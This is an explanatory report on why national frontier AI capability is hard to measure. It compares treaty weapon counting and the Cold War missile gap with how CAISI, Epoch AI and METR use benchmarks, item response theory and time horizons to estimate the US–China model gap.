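# Why a nation's frontier AI capability is hard to measure

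## Why can warheads and warships be counted, and what would counting AI require?

Frontier AI capability means what the most capable general-purpose AI systems can do when people use them well. Each system is a model, a very large set of numbers stored as a file that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or working software. Developers train a model rather than writing its numbers by hand. During training, computers gradually adjust the numbers over enormous amounts of text and other data until the outputs improve. The best models at a given date are called frontier models. Only a few countries produce them, and governments, above all in Washington and Beijing, want to know how their country's models compare with a rival's.

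Comparing AI capabilities helps a state decide when to negotiate. It can expect better terms by waiting if its lead is growing, but should settle early if its lead is shrinking. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, describes the choice with two imaginary nations. The leader can race ahead or enter an agreement that keeps the two roughly level. The other nation can try to cripple the leader's AI, or wait. Neither can choose sensibly without some idea of who is ahead and by how much.

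Rivals in earlier arms races also needed to compare their strength, and they could often do so by counting weapons. James Lewis of CEPA, a think tank in Washington, notes that a simple count of weapons such as battleships or missiles was enough to show who was in the lead, though not whether the leader could use them well. Several features make these weapons suited to counting. A missile is a separate physical object, so it is clear what counts as one. Missiles of one type are similar enough that an analyst who understands one understands the rest. Satellites can photograph silos and shipyards, and inspectors can visit them. Construction is slow, so last year's count is still roughly right. The weapons belong to states, which can order inventories and sign treaties about them. Engineers also know how far a missile flies, how accurately, and how large an explosion it makes.

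### What treaty negotiators counted

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty. The treaty (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922) capped the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) that each power could build up to as old ones wore out. The United States and Britain were allowed 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of about 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.67 : 1.67. The treaty also named the seventy ships that the five powers could keep. A power could lay the keel of a replacement seventeen years after completing the old ship and bring the new one into service after twenty, which left three years for building. It had to tell the others promptly when it laid the keel, so it was difficult to surprise them with a new ship.

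Even so, the negotiators had to agree on how to measure a ship's tonnage. They chose "standard displacement", the weight of the ship crewed, armed and ready for sea, with ammunition, food and fresh water aboard, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. Ships already afloat kept the ratings that their own navies had given them, so the first totals mixed several national methods. The negotiators also had to define a capital ship. A new warship counted as one if it displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun of more than 8 inches, so a cruiser just under both limits added nothing to the capital-ship total.

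New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear arms, used an odder convention. For missiles, the parties counted the warheads mounted, but a heavy bomber counted as one warhead, whatever it could carry. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* puts a bomber's maximum load at 16 to 20. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The parties also agreed when each item began to count: a land-based missile when it first left the factory, a silo when workers had installed and closed its door, and a bomber when its airframe first came out of the assembly building. Each side promised not to hide its weapons from the other's satellites and accepted inspections at its bases.

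Under the 1991 START treaty, some bombers had counted as ten warheads and others as one. Hans Kristensen (2010), an analyst of nuclear forces, calculated that the new rule cut the count of deployed U.S. strategic warheads from about 2,100 to 1,650, and Russia's from about 2,600 to 1,740. This removed some 1,310 warheads from the count without either country dismantling any. The U.S. Department of Defense justified the rule by saying that neither side still kept armed bombers waiting on the runway. American officials also told Kristensen that Washington had wanted to count the actual bomber weapons, but Moscow would not let inspectors into the storage bunkers.

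So the official number was partly a product of bargaining. It was still useful because both sides knew the counting rule. Anyone with decent estimates of the bomber forces could correct for it, as Kristensen did from outside government. The treaty has since lapsed. UN Secretary-General António Guterres (2026) noted in *Statement by the Secretary-General on the occasion of the expiration* that from 5 February 2026 the two countries had no binding limits on their strategic arsenals for the first time in more than half a century.

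### The missile gap

Without a treaty, estimates of another country's weapons could be badly wrong. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence then had to estimate how many ICBMs would follow. According to CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), a file of internal papers, the estimators thought in December 1957 that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. By February 1960 they were projecting 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. In September 1961 they put the actual number at 10 to 25, which made the 1960 projection about 6 to 20 times too high, and even the new estimate turned out to be somewhat high.

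The agencies also disagreed with one another. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA study of the episode by Bird and Bird, reports that the US Army and Navy expected about 50 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961 and the Air Force about 200, with the CIA in between. All the estimates were too high, and the highest came from the service with the most to gain from a large threat. Firm evidence was scarce because Soviet security was tight and U-2 spy planes had not covered most of the areas where missiles might be. Meanwhile, Premier Nikita Khrushchev was boasting of mass production. The estimators reasoned that missiles could have been deployed undetected, so where evidence was missing they relied on what they expected a capable rival to do. They later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better design.

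Satellites did most to correct the error. The first fully successful flight of Corona, a secret American reconnaissance satellite, took place in August 1960 and brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. Settling the question still took another year, because analysts needed pictures of every place where missiles might be to show that they were absent. A Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovskiy, also reported that only a very small number of missiles were operational. When the new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), came out, photographs covered more than half of the most likely deployment areas. The Air Force still dissented and put the number at about 50 launchers. The estimate for medium-range missiles, 250 to 300 launchers, hardly changed. Bird and Bird point out that the gap in ICBMs was in America's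 favour by 1961, and probably as early as 1959.

Past weapons counts were sometimes uncertain too. In February 1961, Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates of Soviet missiles, wrote a briefing note that separated what a missile could do from how many there were. Analysts had monitored the test firings and could estimate accuracy, reliability and explosive yield within tolerable margins. But they had so little evidence about production and deployment that Kent would have preferred to give no figures, had the threat been less serious.

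The difficulty in measuring AI lies on the other side of Kent's line. A country has only a handful of leading models, and a government would learn very little from counting them. It wants to know how capable the best one is, which no photograph will show.

### AI against the same list

A model is a poor unit for counting because its owner can copy the file at will and may offer it in several sizes and settings. Unlike a warship or a missile silo, it has no large structure to observe, and it would fit on a few ordinary storage drives. Rival companies' models also have different strengths, so one that is better at mathematics may be worse at something else. Pruet and colleagues warn that advances made in a small data centre may be "essentially impossible for an adversary to see from outside". Further training or a better method can improve a model in weeks, and its ability may even rise suddenly.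 Private firms own the models, and the same paper roughly estimates that their spending on advanced AI plausibly exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. Nobody can calculate from a model's design exactly which tasks it will manage, so people have to test it.

Testing a model systematically requires a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that testers use to score and compare models. The tasks might be exam questions or software bugs to fix. Companies run benchmarks on their own models. The main outside evaluators include CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation; UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute; and METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities and risks of frontier models.

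Benchmark scores are the closest AI equivalent to a warship's tonnage, but they are a much weaker measure. Top models score close to full marks, and a test may bring out only part of what a model can do. A country's best model may also be unreleased, used or tested only by its maker. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec said in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* that because some Chinese models are not public, the true gap with the United States could be smaller or larger than published comparisons suggest.

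If two governments still wanted an agreed count, they would need counterparts to the rules of 1922 and 2010. Instead of defining the ton, they would choose a set of tasks and decide how much weight to give each one. A rule about tools and computing would replace "standard condition." That rule could greatly affect the count, because Pruet and colleagues observe that many tasks a model fails at low effort come within its reach once it spends enough computing on them. The governments would also need an equivalent of the factory gate, which could be the end of training, the first use inside the company, or release. These rules could be imperfect, like the rule that counts a bomber as one warhead. But outsiders could correct for the bomber rule with simple arithmetic, while evaluators have no comparable correction for a test that understates a model.

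Access would be even harder. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently against objective standards, but there is no equivalent way to detect harmful outcomes from AI in advance. Researchers can examine a network's internal workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

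AI hardware can partly be counted, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are physical objects in buildings that inspectors could visit. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, compared AI with three types of nuclear agreement and concluded that, given certain preparations, the foreseeable problems of verifying rules on AI would be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before. These preparations are substantial, and include secure and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing its owner's secrets, and a first, incomplete inspection system that governments could extend quickly once they had the political will. Baker's conclusion is a serious objection to the view that AI cannot be verified at all. But this kind of verification checks whether a state is following the rules, and a state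 could follow every rule about chips without revealing to its rivals how good its best model is.

### Three meanings of national AI strength

People who ask which country is ahead in AI mean different things. Some mean the best model a country has.

Others mean how much the country can run that model, which depends on its chips and electricity. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring this with National Inference Compute, the sustained rate at which a country can deliver model output of a given quality. In testimony to the US House of Representatives in April 2026, Kyle Chan judged that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to computing power and the race to build human-level AI.

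A third group cares most about use. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told the OpenAI researchers that AI's effect on armed forces depends mainly on how well they absorb it, and compared a military that cannot do so to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Lewis, at CEPA, sees AI as a commercial software tool and the contest as mostly a business one, and so would look at company revenue and market share. A country that uses the second-best model in every ministry and factory may well gain more than a rival whose better model has few users.

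The main subject here is a country's best model, which limits what the country can run or use from its own laboratories and is hardest for governments to observe. There is some reason to treat the model's capability as a single quantity, even though it covers many tasks. Pruet and colleagues report that improvements in mathematics, coding and writing have tended to arrive together, so if the pattern holds, the group that first reaches one threshold will be the first to reach many others.

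## How far apart are the United States and China, according to those who have measured it?

The most detailed public estimates come from CAISI, the US government's evaluator. In May 2026 it judged that the best Chinese model it had tested was about eight months behind the American frontier. In July it found that a newer Chinese model matched an American model released six months earlier. Other observers that summer put the gap at a few weeks, five months or 6%. They disagreed mostly because they used different tests or units.

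### From test results to months

CAISI measures capability lag, which is how many months earlier the leading country had a model as good as the trailing country's best one. To calculate it, CAISI has to combine results from tests of very different difficulty into one score per model, then compare the models' scores and release dates.

It gets the single score from item response theory (IRT), a method that psychologists developed for exams. From a table of students' right and wrong answers, IRT estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. CAISI (2026) treats AI models as the students and the individual tasks in its benchmarks as the questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

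p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model solves a task half the time if its ability equals the task's difficulty, 73% of the time if its ability is one unit higher, and 27% of the time if it is one unit lower.

Statisticians call this the one-parameter model because it describes each task with a single number, its difficulty. The odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) are e^(θ − δ). If two models try the same task, the difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, which depends only on the difference between their abilities. One number therefore describes the gap between two models on every task. This is a strong assumption, since it implies that a model that is better at hacking is better at mathematics by the same factor.

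Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties beforehand, so for the May estimate CAISI found the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It weighted five domains equally (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), and weighted the benchmarks within each domain equally.

CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, and a lead of 200 points means about three times the odds. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 points to every model and every task would not change any predictions.

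Finally, to convert points into months, CAISI plots the scores against release dates and fits a straight trend line to each country's frontier models, meaning those that beat every earlier model from the same country. The lag is the time since the American frontier reached the newest Chinese model's score.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro against GPT-5.5

In the May evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 800. A gap of 460 points means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times those of V4 Pro. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5 has odds of 14 to 1 and solves it about 93% of the time. On a task that V4 Pro solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61% of the time.

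DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. If the American frontier gained 460 points in those eight months, it rose by nearly 60 points a month. CAISI gave each of the two scores a margin of error of 28 points, which is only about half a month of progress at that rate.

The choice of tests matters far more. The scores below are percentages of tasks solved. GPT-5.4 mini is a smaller and cheaper American model.

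| Domain | Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 32 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench | 78 | 41 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | – | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 90 | 97 |
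| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 92 | 96 |

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 score almost the same in mathematics, but both are so close to full marks that the tests leave little room for a difference. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, the gap is 34 percentage points. Even with that gap, the higher-scoring model's odds of success are only about 4.5 times the other's. The ratio is this low partly because tests mix easy tasks that both models solve with hard ones that neither can, which brings their average scores closer together.

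The measured gap also depends on how the tests are weighted. Averaging the percentage gaps in the table gives GPT-5.5 a lead of 20 points if each domain counts equally, but 14 if each of the nine tests does, because the three mathematics tests, where the gap is smaller, then count for more. CAISI's statistical fit does not average percentages, but the choice of weights affects it in the same direction.

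When DeepSeek released V4, it published results on tests it had chosen. On those tests, V4 looked about as good as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which were then about two months old. CAISI put Opus 4.6 at 999 points, which gives it about three times V4's odds. To check that it was running V4 properly, CAISI repeated one of DeepSeek's published tests, GPQA-Diamond, and reproduced the result. So the difference between DeepSeek's two months and CAISI's eight came largely from which tests each side counted. But GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test, so reproducing its result is weaker evidence that CAISI got the best out of V4 on the long software and cyber tasks, where much of the gap lay.

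Two of the nine tests, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, are held-out, meaning their tasks are kept from developers so that nobody can train on them. (A few third parties may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 tasks.) DeepSeek V4 trailed badly on both but was only seven points behind on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing real software bugs. One explanation is that DeepSeek trained its model, deliberately or not, on the public tests or on very similar tasks.

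The table also gives reasons to doubt that this is the whole explanation. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini fell just as sharply between SWE-Bench Verified and PortBench. Unless that model has the same problem, PortBench may just be harder, and so better at separating the strongest models from the rest. The widest gap is also on a public test, a set of security puzzles called CTF-Archive-Diamond. Held-out tests are still safer evidence, but a large gap on one does not prove that a developer trained on the public ones.

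Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, was just as uneven when CAISI tested it in November 2025. It beat GPT-5 by 93% to 92% on one mathematics test but solved only 40% of the tasks on a cyber test, where GPT-5 solved 74%.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), completed in July, found that the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released the previous December, a lag of about six months. On cyber tasks it matched Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of about four months.

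Z.ai again rated its model more favorably, placing GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7, then about two months old, and Opus 4.8, then about three weeks old. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but it scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. That was significantly below the older Opus 4.6 and slightly below DeepSeek V4.

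The tests changed between May and July, so the two-month drop in the measured lag doesn't establish that China gained on the United States. The July tests left out ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek V4 had done badly. Removing it from the May table shrinks the average gap between domains from 20 percentage points to 17, without any change in the models. The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it drops when a strong Chinese model comes out and then grows until the next one.

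Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, it was one of the largest open-weight models ever. On the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026). All three American models were less than two months old. Within hours of the launch, Axios reported in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that developers in blind comparisons run by the evaluator Arena preferred Kimi K3 to every leading American model for building the visible part of websites.

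Within a week, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks for the first time". The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, whose owner, Alibaba, had just released one of the two models on which the claim was based. Chow also quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, as saying, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

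Moonshot's list of tests was a poor basis for an overall comparison. scaling01 counted 24 of the 35 benchmarks as tests of either vision or agents (models that carry out tasks step by step using tools). None covered cyber, biology or chemistry, and none was a serious test of mathematics. The results did support the narrower claim that Kimi K3's coding was comparable with that of current American models.

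scaling01 then worked out Kimi K3's lag on two indexes that combine many tests. The first, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. On that index Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind. The other was the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, and there it was about five months behind.

Epoch's index uses a formula similar to CAISI's. It predicts a model's score on a whole benchmark, rather than on each task, as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The extra parameter, α, describes how steeply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve, so the index can account for how well each benchmark separates models of similar ability. Epoch had few results for Kimi K3 at that point, and scaling01 calculated a preliminary score from those and some of Moonshot's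 own results. On FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier of Epoch's index in that period was American.

### The gap in cyber

Governments care especially about cyber ability and have tested it more often than anything else. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was published a week after the model's launch. On a benchmark of developing attacks on known software flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, both well below the best American models. On a simulated company network with 32 steps to complete, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models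 averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the exercise in one attempt out of ten, while the two strongest American models finished it in six and seven.

Those results do not fit a lead of weeks, at least in cyber, but they rest on less evidence than CAISI's other assessments. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only some of their tests. They based Kimi K3's overall cyber score on one benchmark of 41 tasks, so the score has a wide margin of error. The institutes did not convert the result into a lead in months.

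UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind American models on cyber tasks. It matched an American model from February 2026 on narrow tasks and one from November 2025 on longer exercises. The institute had previously measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This is the best evidence that the cyber gap narrowed, since the same body produced both figures. The comparison concerns open-weight models rather than Chinese models specifically, but the strongest open-weight models in 2026 were Chinese.

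Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. On 17 September, CAISI published an assessment that found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, cite this finding in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Their own tests found that GLM-5.3, like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete attacks without human help. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April and limited access to it because of that ability.

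In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited both findings and concluded that it was no longer safe to assume a six-month American lead in cybersecurity. Yet Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index. The committees relied on one skill and a comparison with a model announced five months earlier, whereas Barry used a broader index. The two conclusions differ by only a month or two, which a change of tests can easily produce.

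### Percentages, points and months

Several widely quoted figures are percentages. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. In July, ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap had fallen from 9% in May to 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% for a year. In October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3%, the "lowest on record". Neither 6% nor 3% could be a record low on a scale that had already reached 2.7% in the spring, so these figures cannot all measure the same thing.

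A percentage gap is also hard to interpret when the scale has no natural zero. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4's score of 800 is 37% below GPT-5.5's 1260. If CAISI had started the scale 1,000 points higher, the gap would be 20%, although the models and all the predictions would be the same. On Epoch AI's scale, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in the spring and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, a difference of 4%. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) appeared in September 2024. At that pace, the 4% gap equals nearly six months of progress.

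Converting points into months is not exact either. Epoch AI reports that from January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points. At 14 points a year, eight points would be about seven months. Epoch also compares the eight points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Frontier models arrive in jumps, so the gap in months depends on which releases are compared. The scores are uncertain as well. Epoch's range for GPT-5.5 runs from about 155 to 166, or about nine months of progress at the usual pace. Most recent models have a similarly wide range, which suggests that they share much of the error and that it affects the distance between two models less.

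### How much better is the better model?

Test scores are better for ranking models than for measuring the gaps between them. CAISI and Epoch both assume a particular S-shaped curve linking ability to success, and that curve determines how large each gap looks. Another curve could fit the same answers about as well. It would mostly preserve the ranking but widen some gaps and narrow others.

Even if the odds are exactly right, the practical value of GPT-5.5's 460-point lead depends on the work, so GPT-5.5 is not "14 times better" in any general sense. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks, each of which DeepSeek V4 solves half the time and GPT-5.5 93% of the time. If every task has to succeed at the first attempt, and failures are independent, DeepSeek V4 completes about one project in a thousand and GPT-5.5 about one in two. But if the user can check each answer and allow ten attempts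 per task, both models will almost always finish, and the lead makes little difference.

Expressing the gap in months avoids part of this problem. An analyst can find that a Chinese model has caught up with an American one from last August just by ranking the models correctly. The size of the differences between the models matters only if the analyst fits trend lines. But a gap in months does not show how far apart the two countries are in ability, which depends on how fast the leader was improving. An eight-month lead is much bigger if the odds rose fourteenfold in that time than if progress was slow.

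These estimates also describe the past. A government planning around its lead would rather know how long its rival will take to reach today's best model. scaling01 also estimated that, if the trend for Chinese models held, they would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its release, although Kimi K3's backward-looking lag on the same index was about five months. The trends of Moonshot and Z.ai taken alone gave just under nine months. Such forecasts assume that nothing changes the pace. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models might end up as much as nine months behind. The pressures on Chinese developers included export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

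### Can CAISI judge a race that its own government is in?

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, so it has a stake in the contest it measures. Its reports also cover more than capability. A September 2025 evaluation from its parent agency, NIST (2025), found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. That may be worth knowing, but it makes CAISI look less neutral, and a sceptic could suspect that CAISI picked tests that suit American models.

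CAISI responds that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not choose them based on results. This rules out the simplest kind of cheating, dropping the tests on which DeepSeek V4 did well, but it does not show that the five domains were a fair choice. Outsiders also cannot check the PortBench results by rerunning the test, because it is kept secret to prevent developers from training on it.

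Epoch, which is outside government, puts the average lag at seven months. This is close to CAISI's figures, which is some reassurance about them. CAISI has also published findings unfavorable to American companies. It found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than the nearest comparable American model on five of the seven tests where it compared prices.

The direction of any bias is also less clear than it was for the US Air Force during the missile gap. An American evaluator of AI might report a comfortable lead to please its government, or a narrow one to help justify more spending. The developers' interest is clearer, because a model that seems to match the frontier is easier to sell. Both DeepSeek and Z.ai placed their models closer to the frontier than CAISI did.

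## What happens when models solve nearly the whole test?

On the three mathematics tests in CAISI's May evaluation, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored between 96% and 100%. These tests are saturated, meaning the top models score so high that the results no longer distinguish them.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how models came close to the highest achievable score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from history to law. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so even a perfect candidate would score little more than 93%. AI companies have stopped reporting their MMLU results. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks for language models and found nearly half of them saturated, older ones more often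 than newer ones.

Saturation can make a lead seem to disappear. Suppose the leading country's model stays 400 points ahead on CAISI's scale, which means it has ten times the odds of solving any task. When the trailing model solves 50% of a test, the leader solves 91%. After both improve by 600 points, the trailing model solves 97% and the leader 99.7%. The gap has dropped from 41 percentage points to less than three, although neither country has gained on the other.

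### How much a task reveals

Item response theory, the method behind CAISI's scores, shows how much information a saturated test loses. A task that a model solves with probability p contributes p(1 − p) to what testers learn about the model's ability. This is largest, at 0.25, when success is a coin toss. It approaches zero as success becomes certain, because a pass that everyone expected barely changes the estimate. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, is

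standard error = 1 / √(sum of p(1 − p) over all tasks).

If a test has 100 equally difficult tasks and a model solves half of them, the sum is 25 and the error is 0.2 units of ability, or about 35 points on CAISI's scale, where one unit is about 174 points. If the model solves 97%, the sum is 2.9 and the error is almost three times as large.

| Success rate on 100 tasks | Information per task | Standard error (units) | Standard error (points) |
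|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 35 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.25 | 43 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.33 | 58 |
| 97% | 0.029 | 0.59 | 102 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 1.01 | 175 |

The difference between two models' scores combines the errors in both, so its error is about 1.4 times that of a single score. If both models solve about 97% of the tasks, their scores have to differ by roughly 280 points before a tester can be 95% confident that the difference isn't chance. CAISI's May figures imply that the American frontier was gaining nearly 60 points a month, so a real lead of four months could go undetected. When both models solve about half the tasks, the required difference is less than 100 points, or under two months of progress. Matching that precision at a 97% success rate would take about 860 tasks instead of 100.

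Running the same tasks repeatedly helps less than the formula implies, because the formula treats every attempt as independent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that all of a model's attempts at a task ended the same way in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%.

A perfect score sets no upper limit on a model's ability. GPT-5.5 scored 100% on one of CAISI's mathematics tests, and a far stronger model would have scored the same. CAISI addresses this by combining 16 benchmarks, but its estimate for a top model then depends mostly on the harder ones. Its mathematics tests have a fifth of the weight in the fit but provide little information about how strong GPT-5.5 is.

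### METR's time horizon

METR measures models in hours of human work rather than test scores. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes half the time. This puts very different models on one scale. By Lee's account, GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds, GPT-4's four minutes and GPT-5's three hours.

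The version that METR used in early 2026 had 228 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as a factual question about a programming language, took a person seconds, and the longest took about 30 hours. METR recruited software engineers and timed them, typically collecting about four attempts per task. It left out the failed attempts and took the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. The geometric mean of two hours and eight hours, for example, is four hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurements, often because too few people succeeded, so it relied on an expert's estimate.

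Each model then attempts each task, usually eight times, and a program marks the result as a pass or a fail. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for the chance of success:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve that CAISI uses, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β describes how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones. It then repeatedly refits the curve to random selections of task groups, tasks and attempts from its data, and the spread of the results gives the margin of error.

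Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but it reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to a little over an hour. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can be trusted with every shorter task. It also doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours, since METR ignores how long the model takes.

### From 5.3 to 66 hours

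The estimate for Opus 4.6 was also very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the tests had few very long tasks. Only 19 took people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time. No task took more than 30 hours, so METR had no failures on longer tasks that could set an upper limit on the estimate. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate to eight hours or 20.

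The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom. Horizons were then doubling about every four months, so the interval covers more than 14 months of progress, much more than the eight-month gap CAISI found between the United States and China. A comparison between two models should be less uncertain, because both attempt the same tasks and their estimates share part of the error.

Failures on easy tasks can raise a model's estimated time horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person a few minutes. Those failures flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve can cross the 50% line at a longer task. When METR changed the record so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered record was strictly better. In a January note, METR (2026) explained that improvement on the longest tasks can also lower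 a model's 80% horizon, because a two-parameter curve cannot fit very long and very short tasks separately.

The human times are also rough. METR's March analysis suggests that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Most of the longest recorded times are probably overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything between no change and a 60% reduction.

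### New tasks in November 2026

METR's November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that publicly available models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

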